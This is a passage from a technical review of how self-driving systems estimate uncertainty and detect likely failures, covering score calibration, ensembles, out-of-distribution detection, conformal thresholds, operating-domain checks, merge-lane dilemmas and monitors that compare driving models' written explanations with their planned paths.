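### Correcting the scores

The usual remedy is to adjust the scores after training, using labelled images that the network has not trained on. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number. With a temperature of 2, a logit of 3 becomes 1.5, and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.82. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the logit, and isotonic regression replaces each score with a value from a rising step function. These adjustments take almost no computing time. But an adjustment that treats all detections alike cannot move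 a correct detection above a wrong one that had a higher score, so it doesn't help a threshold separate the two.

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested such corrections on two 3D detectors, one using cameras and the other lidar, with recordings from Boston and Singapore. They fitted the corrections on 40 per cent of the validation data and tested them on the rest. They then repeated the test on data with ten kinds of artificial degradation, each at three levels of severity. The table gives the calibration errors:

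| Correction | Camera | Camera, degraded | Lidar | Lidar, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Isotonic, same for all classes | 7.5% | 12.0% | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Isotonic, separate for each class | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Separate, adjusted for familiarity | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Fitting a separate correction for each class of object, such as cars or traffic cones, made the largest difference. The last row shows the team's own method, which also measures how closely a detection's internal features resemble those of correct detections in training. This takes 0.6 to 9 milliseconds, depending on the version. It helped only slightly here, but more when the team trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1 to 3.6 per cent.

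Even with the best correction, the lidar detector's error was more than three times as high on degraded data as on normal data. The correction is based on how often the detector was wrong in the conditions where engineers collected the calibration data, and the detector will be wrong more often in heavy snow.

### Asking several networks

A score of 0.5 can come from either data uncertainty or model uncertainty. To tell these apart, engineers can use a deep ensemble, which is a set of networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. They run all the networks on the same image.

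The calculation uses entropy, which measures how undecided a probability is. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a shape is a pedestrian, it is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, set out the standard way to split it. The entropy of the networks' average output is the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies is the data uncertainty, and the remainder is the model uncertainty. For four networks, the results might be:

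| Outputs | Average | Total | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.93 bits | 0.76 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

In the first row, the image is ambiguous to all four networks, though a closer view might resolve the ambiguity. In the second, each network is confident, but their outputs conflict because the same training data supports two different interpretations of the image. The average output is 0.5 in both cases. In the last row, the networks agree, so the calculation would not reveal an error they all shared.

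The standard deviation of the outputs is a simpler measure of disagreement. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) calculates it across a group of separately trained stop-sign detectors and uses it as a proxy for uncertainty.

Dropout sampling needs only one network. The software runs it several times on the same image, switching off a different random set of units each time, and compares the outputs. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), engineers can add this method to an existing network, but the method often underestimates model uncertainty.

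Both methods need many passes through a network, and computing time grows in proportion to the number of passes (*GroupEnsemble*, 2026). *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on the speed of a detector trained on 70,000 frames from BDD100K, a large collection of American road images. The ordinary detector processed 22 images a second. Ensembles of five networks processed 6.1 or 3.4, depending on how they combined their boxes, and versions with ten dropout passes processed at most 2.6. A single network with an extra output for data uncertainty processed 15.

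Feng and colleagues concluded that neither ensembles nor dropout improved the uncertainty estimates enough to justify the extra computation. They suggest that the training set was so large that little model uncertainty remained. The ensembles had no clear advantage on images from two other datasets either.

Combining boxes is also difficult because the software has to work out which boxes from different networks belong to the same object. When Beemelmanns and colleagues combined six camera networks, the calibration error was 9.1 per cent, slightly worse than 8.6 per cent for one uncorrected network. Mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, fell from 38 to 33 per cent. The software tended to merge the boxes of objects that often stand close together, such as traffic cones and barriers.

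### Uncertainty from a single pass

An evidential network estimates model uncertainty in one pass. Instead of one probability, it produces an amount of evidence for each answer. With *e*₁ for "pedestrian" and *e*₂ for "not a pedestrian", a common version calculates

*p* = (*e*₁ + 1) / (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + 2)  and  *u* = 2 / (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + 2)

where *p* is the probability of a pedestrian and *u* is the uncertainty due to lack of evidence. If both amounts are 49, the probability is 0.5 and *u* is only 0.02, because there is plenty of evidence and it is evenly divided. If both amounts are zero, the probability is again 0.5 but *u* is 1. One network can therefore represent the difference between the first two rows of the ensemble table.

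Feng and colleagues mention this approach as a way to avoid the extra computation of repeated passes. Its weakness is that the network learns the amounts of evidence from the same training data as everything else. If an unfamiliar object shares the features that the network associates with pedestrians, the network may output strong evidence for a pedestrian.

### Comparing the input with the training data

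Some methods try to detect out-of-distribution input directly, by measuring how far an image or its features lie from those in training. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

*d* = √((**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**))

Here **x** describes the new input, **μ** is the average for a class in the training data, and **S** records how the features vary together. With only one feature, the formula gives the number of standard deviations between the input and the average.

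Henriksson, Berger and colleagues applied this to networks that label every pixel of a road scene in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024). They took three networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images mostly from German cities, and rejected pixels whose outputs were too far from those of correctly classified training pixels. They aimed for an error measure of at most 15 per cent while keeping at least half of the pixels.

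On Cityscapes images from cities not used in training, all three networks met the target while keeping at least 98 per cent of the pixels. On validation images from Karlsruhe, they could keep 46, 86 and 93 per cent. On American images from BDD100K, they could keep less than 1 per cent. On Audi's A2D2 images from south-eastern Germany, one network could keep 43 per cent and the other two no more than 1 per cent. Rejecting more pixels sometimes increased the error because it removed correct ones. The method therefore worked best where the networks were already fairly accurate. Different cameras and labelling rules explain part of the decline. However, the test conditions were also easier than those on the road, because the range of thresholds was adapted to each image, which a moving car could not do.

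Reconstruction error is another measure of unfamiliarity. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. If it was trained only on ordinary driving, it rebuilds similar scenes well and strange ones badly. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco et al., 2019) describes SelfOracle, a monitor that averages this error over recent images and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold set from errors in normal driving.

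The monitor was tested in 72 simulated drives, with three steering networks on three tracks, in normal conditions and in combinations of darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as correct only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the best-performing type of autoencoder predicted 77 per cent of the failures. It raised false alarms in 4.6 per cent of the windows in normal conditions and 12 per cent in unusual ones. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so the normal rate means roughly 55 false alarms an hour. A stricter threshold cut this to about two an hour, but the monitor then predicted only 56 per cent of the failures.

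In a follow-up, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared SelfOracle with ensembles and dropout sampling on 265 simulated failures. Some failures came from bad weather, and others from steering networks with deliberately introduced flaws. The results are averages for warnings one, two and three seconds ahead:

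| Monitor | Failures predicted | Alarms that were correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |

Ensembles did far better here than in object detection, and they needed few computing resources. The steering network is under 5 megabytes and produces a single steering value, so there are no boxes to match. The results are still weak evidence about false alarms in everyday driving, because the test data included only one ordinary sunny drive for each of the three groups of failures.

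### Confident errors on unfamiliar input

All these methods can fail when an unfamiliar object resembles a familiar one in the features the network has learned. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained only to tell cars from trucks. Its training doesn't require it to learn what makes a dog different from both, so it may label a dog as a truck with high confidence.

Researchers trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to pick out pictures of dogs. Given one dog and one familiar image, the method rated the dog as less familiar only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, because the network's features for cats and dogs overlapped. In a larger test with 14 image classifiers, methods based on the networks' uncertainty, set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar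 ones on average.

More training data does not necessarily help. Model uncertainty shrinks as familiar examples are added, so the networks in an ensemble may all come to give the same wrong answer, as in the last row of the ensemble table. Engineers can add an "anything else" class to the training, but Li and colleagues found that this works only if later surprises resemble the examples in that class. They name autonomous driving as a case where the surprises keep changing. Their experiments used general photographs rather than road scenes, but a driving network could have the same gap in what it has learned. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) explains that perfect detection of unfamiliar data is impossible in general when that data overlaps with familiar data.

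### Strange input and coming failures

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar input may not be a good safety monitor, because a network can process an unfamiliar scene correctly and make errors on a familiar one. Guérin and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated a perfect detector by using labels that marked each image as familiar or unfamiliar. In most of their tests it missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because these occurred on familiar images. For some kinds of unfamiliar image, it also rejected many correct answers.

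The driving simulations show both problems. When Grewal and colleagues tested flawed steering networks in ordinary sunshine, SelfOracle predicted only 57 per cent of the failures, compared with 92 per cent for the ensemble of five. The images were familiar, so an autoencoder could detect little that was unusual in them. In Stocco and colleagues' bad-weather drives, SelfOracle's accuracy hardly fell when they required earlier warnings. They suspect this is because the tracks contained unusual features throughout. SelfOracle may therefore have been responding to the weather as much as to an approaching failure.

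*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also cites recent studies in which methods designed to detect unfamiliar input generally did worse at detecting failures. An alternative is to train a monitor on the failures themselves. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* by labelling an image unsafe if a detector, YOLOv8, had missed any people in it. Their monitor learned to compare YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and to reject an image if the two did not match.

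Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3 per cent of the people in the test images. With the new monitor's threshold set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, YOLOv8 found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, but still missed about one in six. Three methods for detecting unfamiliar input raised the figure only to between 65.1 and 65.5 per cent. The gap was smaller on images with rain, snow or fog, where YOLOv8 found 71.4 per cent of the people with the new monitor and at most 68.3 per cent with the other three methods. The test images were everyday photographs, not driving data. A car using the new monitor also has to run a second vision network.

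A monitor may not need access to a network's internal features to detect likely failures. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) trained monitors for LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, and VAD, which plans a path. Given one failure and one success, a monitor that used LaneSegNet's internal features ranked them correctly 78 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for a monitor that used only the network's outputs. For VAD, a monitor that used internal features scored 87 per cent, while one that used the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 92 per cent. Part of this success probably comes from recognising difficult situations, since an error in a planned path tends to grow with speed. Such a monitor can be useful, but its success does not show that the network represents its own uncertainty.

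### A guarantee, with a condition

None of these monitors comes with a limit on how many objects the detector will miss. Conformal prediction can provide one. Engineers choose α, the highest average share of missed objects that they will accept, and run the detector on *n* labelled images that were not part of its training. They then find the highest score threshold at which

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) *R* + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

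where *R* is the average share of objects missed in those images. The extra terms allow for the possibility that the next image will be worse. With 100 images and an α of 20 per cent, *R* can be at most 19.2 per cent. For an α of 0.1 per cent, the engineers need at least 999 images, and with exactly 999 the detector must not miss a single object in any of them. Once they have set the threshold, the method adds practically no computing time in the car.

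The guarantee holds on average over many images, not for each image. It also assumes that the new image and the calibration images are "exchangeable", as if they had been shuffled together and the new one drawn at random. Driving often breaks this assumption, because a car that enters fog will process thousands of foggy images in a row.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured the consequences in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, using an α of 20 per cent. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days made the detector miss between 28 and 36 per cent of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night images brought the misses back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car could hardly brake for all of these, so the guarantee on misses is of little use by itself.

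The results were better on DAWN, a collection of about 1,000 traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. A single threshold for all weather missed 25 per cent of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept misses below 20 per cent in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. But the car must identify the weather to select the right threshold, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

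Taylor and colleagues therefore propose to choose the balance between misses and false alarms directly. Suppose that one miss is as costly as λ false alarms, and that a box has a probability *p* of containing a real object. Keeping the box has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and discarding it has an expected cost of λ*p*. The software should therefore keep the box if

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.1 if a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, and 0.01 if it is as bad as 99. The rule works only if *p* is well calibrated, and the team has not yet combined it with a guarantee on misses.

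### Comparing sensors and successive images

A car with both cameras and lidar can compare their results, which is useful because the two sensors have trouble with different things. Feng and colleagues found that a camera detector's uncertainty about another car's position and size rose when something partly hid that car (a correlation of 0.49) but hardly changed with distance (0.09). A lidar detector's uncertainty was more strongly correlated with distance (0.55) than with occlusion (0.13), because fewer laser points land on a distant car.

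*PRIMEDrive-CoT* (Mandalika, V and Nambiar, 2025) detects objects mainly with lidar and verifies them with camera images. Its uncertainty score adds the entropy of the object's class to the difference between the object's estimated direction and a reference direction. Its test scenes come from the CARLA simulator, where sensor data is cleaner than on real roads.

Comparing detections from two sensors takes little computing if the car already runs both detectors, but the sensors have to be synchronised. For a car travelling at 25 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second between them shifts a stationary object's apparent position by 2.5 metres. A disagreement shows that at least one sensor is wrong, but not which one.

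Agreement between two sensors is less reassuring when both can fail for the same reason. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5 per cent of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.25 per cent of pedestrians. But if fog hides 2 per cent of pedestrians from both sensors, both will miss at least 2 per cent, which is eight times as many.

Successive images provide another check, since a pedestrian cannot vanish for a tenth of a second. Software can also combine evidence over time, but images taken a tenth of a second apart are far from independent, because they share the same glare and go through the same network. If the odds were even to begin with and three independent images each favoured a pedestrian by 3 to 1, the combined odds would be 27 to 1, a probability of 96 per cent. With images taken so close together, the true probability may be little higher than the 75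 per cent from a single image.

Engineers therefore need to check calibration both before and after combining the images. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) does this for a system that predicts lane changes by updating its estimate over time. The combined estimate's calibration error was below 10 per cent for all the models and below 6 per cent for the best. Methods such as isotonic regression then reduced it further.

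Combining images can also delay a warning. If a monitor such as SelfOracle averages its error over ten images at ten images a second, a sudden change takes one second to affect the average fully, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 25 metres.

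## How does a vehicle notice that it does not know what to do?

A car can correctly detect every vehicle, lane line and sign around it and still have no reliable way to proceed. The road may be outside the conditions the car was designed for, or every available move may break a rule. Uncertainty scores for individual objects do not reveal these problems, because the car has perceived the objects correctly.

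### Checking the operating conditions

The simplest check is whether the car is still inside its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to drive in. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), a standard from ASAM, an industry association, divides these conditions into scenery (road types and infrastructure), environment (weather and light) and dynamic objects (vehicles and pedestrians). A map can supply the road type, junctions and bends long before the car reaches them. The car's sensors can measure light, rain and nearby traffic, and online services can report weather, congestion and roadworks further ahead.

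ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), an international standard for specifying these domains, does not cover how a vehicle should monitor them. Monitoring is difficult partly because many limits are vague and sensors are imprecise. Suppose a system may drive in up to 4 millimetres of rain an hour, and its rain sensor can be wrong by 1 millimetre. In steady rain near the limit, a yes-or-no check could switch back and forth every few seconds. In *Operational Design Domain Monitoring with Uncertain Measurements*, Charmet, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2024) use degrees of membership instead. Rain of 2 millimetres an hour might count as fully inside the domain, 4 as half inside and 6 as fully outside. They demonstrated the method in simulation and suggest that safety rules could depend on the degree of membership.

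A list of conditions also leaves gaps. Twelve conditions with four possible values each have almost 17 million combinations, so nobody can test them all, and definitions often rely on simplifications, as *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) points out. Giving each condition its own range, the obvious simplification, can permit untested combinations. If engineers have tested a car at up to 80 km/h in rain and 130 km/h on dry roads, separate ranges for rain and speed would permit 130 km/h in the rain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the boundary from recorded conditions, which could exclude such combinations, but it still describes these domains as approximations of the real conditions.

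*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the limits engineers set on position, speed or weather do not always match the range of data that matters to a learned component. For example, "motorway by day" includes low winter sun on wet asphalt, which may be rare in a network's training data. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead learns readable rules from the conditions in which an object detector performed reliably, then uses those rules as a monitor.

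Some hard scenes involve none of the conditions on the list. For example, a police officer may wave traffic through a red light on a dry, sunny road that meets every requirement.

### Forecasting the system's own performance

A domain check applies to the present moment, but a driver who is not watching the road needs advance warning of a problem. In *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation*, Rodrigues de Campos, Knauss and colleagues (2024) built an estimator that forecasts when a car's automation will become unavailable and when it will become available again. They used a Volvo XC90 with Pilot Assist, a level 2 system, and treated Pilot Assist as a black box.

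The estimator divides the route into segments of 10 metres. For each one, it looks up the road class, lane markings, junctions and roadworks, and it also uses the car's own report of whether lane detection is good enough. Every condition has a coefficient between 0 and 1, which the team set partly from recorded drives and partly by judgement. The score for a segment is

*A* = 5 × *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

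where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the coefficients. These are some of them:

| Condition | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Main motorway or rural road, clear weather, free-flowing traffic | 1 |
| Left or right line missing | 0.98 |
| Light rain | 0.83 |
| Congestion | 0.83 |
| Heavy rain | 0.75 |
| Roadworks | 0.75 |
| Sharp bend | 0.5 |
| Urban road, roundabout or missing centre line | 0 |

In the normal setting, the estimator counts automation as available if the score is at least 3.76. Automation therefore stays available in light rain alone, which scores 4.15, but not in light rain with congestion, which scores 3.44. Roadworks alone score 3.75, just below the threshold. A conservative setting requires 4.95, which rules out even a road with one side line missing, and an optimistic setting requires only 1.99. The lowest coefficient also identifies a reason that the system can show the driver.

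The estimator then finds the next two points on the route where availability changes, and uses the expected speed to convert the distances to them into times. The forecast therefore covers the current stretch and the following one. In the tests, each stretch lasted between a few seconds and 10 minutes.

Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues designed the estimator using 20 hours of driving on one Swedish route. They refined it using 16 hours on a second route, where seven employees of the companies involved then drove for another 70 hours. Its F1 score was 0.994 for stretches with automation available and 0.981 for those without. The forecast times were wrong by up to a minute, but mostly by less than 20 seconds. Errors grew with the length of the stretch, as one would expect from a method that relies on predicted speed. For example, a point 10 kilometres away is 400 seconds ahead at 90 km/h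 but 450 seconds at 80 km/h.

These scores probably overstate how well the estimator would do on an unfamiliar road. The team repeatedly corrected the route data and describes the work as a proof of concept, not a test of how well the method generalises. The team had no live weather or traffic data during the drives, so it could evaluate those inputs only in simulation.

The estimator also mainly predicts whether Pilot Assist will be available, rather than how well it will drive. A lane-keeping system that stays on while the car drifts would count as available. The team made an exception for towns, setting the coefficient to zero because they considered Pilot Assist unsafe there, even though it could sometimes be switched on.

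### Several futures, several plans

Even inside its domain, what a car should do may depend on what another road user does next. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s, and an oncoming car may turn across its path 70 metres ahead. The automated car must stop if the other car turns, and should keep going otherwise. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 50 metres, so if it holds its speed, it has one second before it must choose between braking and continuing.

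*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, distinguishes reactive planners from proactive ones. A reactive planner follows its normal plan until it detects the turn, then switches to a fallback. A proactive planner looks for a path that keeps both options open until it has to branch. In the example, the car could slow gently at 2 m/s² from the start, which would give it 2.25 seconds to find out what the other driver is doing and still stop in time. If no such shared path exists, any plan will fail in one of the possible futures, which is a much better reason for a warning than the existence of two possible futures alone.

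Uncertainty about the scene matters only if it affects the decision. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a system that simulates the penalties of different plans to decide when an uncertainty deserves slower, more thorough reasoning. Suppose an object on the road is equally likely to be an empty bag or a solid box. Driving on has a penalty of 0 if it is a bag and 100 if it is a box, while moving around it has a penalty of 5 either way. Without more information, the best choice is to move around it. If the car knew what the object was, it would move around only a box, and the expected penalty would fall from 5 to 2.5, so the information is worth 2.5. If the car has to change lanes there anyway, the object is just as ambiguous but the information is worth nothing.

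The planner's own output can also indicate doubt. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025) uses a planner that produces several candidate paths for each image, and calculates

*u* = (α*V*₁ + β*V*₂) / (α + β)

Here *V*₁ is how much the candidates differ within one image, *V*₂ is how much they change between images, and α and β are weights. The system asks for human input when the score is high. But a wide spread can be harmless. If half the paths pass to the left of a bollard and half to the right, both routes may be fine. The spread can also be narrow because all the candidates share the same mistake.

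Disagreement among separately trained steering networks, which Grewal and colleagues used to predict failures, is another possible sign of doubt.

### Low confidence in the steering

Some networks turn a camera image directly into a steering angle, but the angle alone doesn't show how confident the network is. *CARIL* (Delavari, Khalil and Kwon, 2025) therefore adds a second output that divides the steering range into 11 bins and gives each a probability. The software checks the highest probability, the entropy across all 11 bins, and whether the steering angle falls in or next to the most likely bin.

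If one bin has a probability of at least 0.9, the car uses the original angle when it agrees with that bin, and otherwise the software replaces it with a value from the bin. When no bin reaches 0.5 and the entropy is above 1.5, the network is very uncertain, and the car keeps the original angle. With natural logarithms, an even spread over five bins gives an entropy of 1.61. In the remaining cases, the software draws random values around the original angle and averages them, which on average leaves the angle unchanged.

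The second output therefore corrects the steering only when it is confident, and even the greatest uncertainty does not trigger a fallback. Suppose the road divides around a barrier and the network has learned from drivers who went left and right equally often. The second output might give each side 50 per cent, while the steering output, which training pushes towards the average, might point the car at the barrier. The entropy would be only 0.69, and the averaging step would leave the car on roughly the same course. Delavari and colleagues mention handing control to a person as one possible response, but their correction method does not do this.

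In the CARLA simulator, the method improved trajectory accuracy by up to 50 per cent compared with a network that had only the steering output. The three test routes were in a virtual town that also supplied part of the training data, and all the training images showed clear weather at noon. The result is therefore evidence that the method steers more smoothly in familiar surroundings, but it does not show that the method can recognise unfamiliar ones.

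### A merge lane that ends beside a full motorway

At the end of an entrance ramp, a car may detect every object clearly and compute its steering with high confidence, yet have no gap long enough to merge into safely. Suppose the car is travelling at 22 m/s (79 km/h) with 150 metres of merge lane left, and lorries in the next lane are travelling at the same speed, 30 metres apart. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, if all the vehicles brake equally hard, the car needs 11 metres to the lorry ahead if its response time is half a second. The lorry behind needs 22 metres if its driver takes one second to respond. The car itself is 4.5 metres long, so the gap has to be 37.5 metres, which is 7.5 metres more than the lorries leave.

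The map shows where the lane ends and the sensors measure the gaps, so the software can easily detect that none is large enough. It also has little time to respond. At 3 m/s², the car needs 81 metres to stop, so it must start braking in about three seconds. Its options are:

| Option | Problem |
|---|---|
| Stop before the lane ends | The car must later join fast traffic from a standstill |
| Move into a 30-metre gap | The distances are unsafe unless a lorry driver makes room |
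| Continue along the shoulder | The car crosses a solid line |

*eRSS-RAMP* (2024), an extension of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, uses the first option. If there is still not enough space, the car must stop before the end of the lane and try again. This avoids an immediate conflict with the lorries but makes the next attempt harder. Accelerating from rest to 22 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 11 seconds, in which the car covers 121 metres and a lorry covers 242. The lorry behind would therefore have to be about 143 metres away when the car pulls out. If the gaps in traffic are only 30 metres, the car could have to wait until rush hour ends.

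Merging earlier does not solve the problem either. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) explains that a slower vehicle has a better chance of finding an acceptable gap, but disrupts traffic and increases the risk of sudden braking. A vehicle that waits until the end of the lane matches traffic better but needs a longer gap. If it finds none and merges anyway, it may cause a crash unless other vehicles slow down.

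Traffic law may not settle what a vehicle should do. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) examines two German rules. One gives traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway the right of way, and the other requires drivers to let vehicles in one at a time where a lane ends. According to the paper, the rules contradict each other because the traffic code does not make the second an exception to the first. A driver who wants to merge is not allowed to force others to let them in.

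Engineers can rank the rules in advance, so the planner breaks the least important one when it cannot obey them all. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks the rule against crossing a solid line above the rule against crossing a dashed one. In one simulated scene, its planner crosses the dashed line because a faster car has left a gap. In another, changing lanes would cause a collision, so the planner breaks a lower-ranked speed rule and stops.

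A ranking always produces an answer, which could hide that the car is in trouble. A monitor should therefore report which rule the planner has relaxed and for how long. Stopping at a red light and stopping at the end of a merge lane look the same in the speed data, but only the second means the car is stuck.

Human drivers who need a gap in traffic often persuade somebody to make room. Some planners try to do the same by predicting how other drivers will respond to the car's movements, but the gap may never open if a driver does not respond as predicted. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, note that developers mostly evaluate these planners in simulation without human drivers.

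### Models that write out their reasons

Some newer driving systems, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and produce a written explanation as well as a path. For example, a model might output "slow down for the red traffic light", followed by a series of positions for the car to follow. If the text and the path do not match, something may be wrong.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this idea on Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model that plans 6.4 seconds ahead. They ran it in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives, and collected 150 explanations, each paired with a path. People first judged whether each explanation was accurate, safe and logical. Fifty failed, 43 of them at least partly because they misdescribed the scene. One explanation gave a vehicle directly ahead as the reason for keeping a distance, but that vehicle was in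 the next lane.

Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the path. Yu and colleagues built three kinds of monitor to find these mismatches automatically. The first converts the text and the path into fixed labels, such as "turn left", and compares them. The second gives a language model the text and the raw positions, and asks it to score the match from 1 to 5. The third also gives the language model the car's position relative to its lane.

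The lane information matters because a bend in the road can look like a manoeuvre. One explanation described a nudge left around a bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The road curved right, and the car had moved left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. The path was correct, but only the monitor with lane information identified it as correct.

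| Monitor | Mismatches found (of 26) | Matching pairs flagged (of 74) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, raw positions | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane information | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Jev 1.14, with lane information | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

Paths that did not match their explanations were more often unsafe (7 of 26) than paths that did (2 of 74). The best monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones. The better of two versions of SelfOracle, the monitor based on reconstruction error, flagged three of the nine and raised 16 false alarms. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the best monitor flagged only seven. Five of those 15 matched their explanations, so even a perfect check for mismatches would have missed them.

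Speed is another obstacle, because Alpamayo makes a new plan ten times a second. With lane information, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds per check, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 94 metres. Jev, which returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, took about 0.1 seconds but raised many more false alarms. Yu and colleagues did not time Opus. Waiting for two mismatches in a row can reduce false alarms. With a small language model, this raised precision from 58 to 88 per cent but lowered sensitivity from 88 to 60 per cent.

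The sample is small, and one person labelled most of it. The team also did not let the alarms influence the driving, so it is unclear whether acting on them would prevent crashes.

### Language models that judge whether a person should take over

A language model can also assess the situation itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one on radar and video data to predict collision risk and then rate the need for a takeover (*Collision risk prediction and takeover requirements assessment*). The model also assesses whether a takeover would be dangerous, as it may be when several road users are moving nearby. The researchers report that this reduces unnecessary takeovers in simple scenes and unsafe ones in complicated scenes.

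The model's accuracy in predicting collision risk was 88 per cent, which is hard to interpret without separate figures for misses and false alarms.

*AURA* (Ma, He et al., 2026) uses two takeover triggers for a delivery robot that drives on pavements. The first projects the robot's planned path onto the camera image, including the space the robot will occupy. If more than 10 per cent of that area overlaps with walls, obstacles or other impassable regions, it triggers a takeover. The second uses a large vision-language model to compare the planned path with one that a human operator drove. It triggers a takeover if, for example, the robot is about to take a wrong turn or is standing still when the operator would move.

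The second trigger can detect mistakes that involve no obstacle, but it needs the human's path, which a car driving alone does not have. Ma and colleagues used both triggers to compare navigation methods on 29 recorded scenarios, with deliberately inaccurate target points. Brief text instructions reduced the share of time under human control from 22.4 to 12.5 per cent, if each intervention is assumed to have lasted two seconds. This is evidence of how much work the robot needs from its operator, but not of how often the triggers were right, because the same triggers determined when an intervention was necessary.

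### Are stated reasons good evidence of doubt?

A model's explanation can be useful evidence only if it is connected to how the model drives. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that some models generate the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. Developers can reward agreement between the text and the path during training, but *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that constraints guaranteed to hold still come mainly from rule-based software outside the model.

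Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested the connection between explanation and path by editing the explanations of four models and measuring how far the paths moved. They subtracted the effect of harmless rewording and compared the remaining movement with the effect of blanking the cameras. For AutoVLA, in one set of scenes, deleting the text had 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, while replacing the decision in the text with one from another scene had only 0.5 per cent. This model needed some text, but the meaning of the text hardly affected the path. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to meaning, but rewriting its decision still had only 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras.

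But AutoVLA's unedited paths went in the direction stated in its text in 187 of 202 scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5's in only 71 of 155. Agreement does not show that the text caused the path, since both can come from the same images. Alpamayo's low figure may be partly an artefact of how Manalu and colleagues measured direction. They used the side on which the path ended, and a bend can reverse that result, as in Yu and colleagues' example of the bin.

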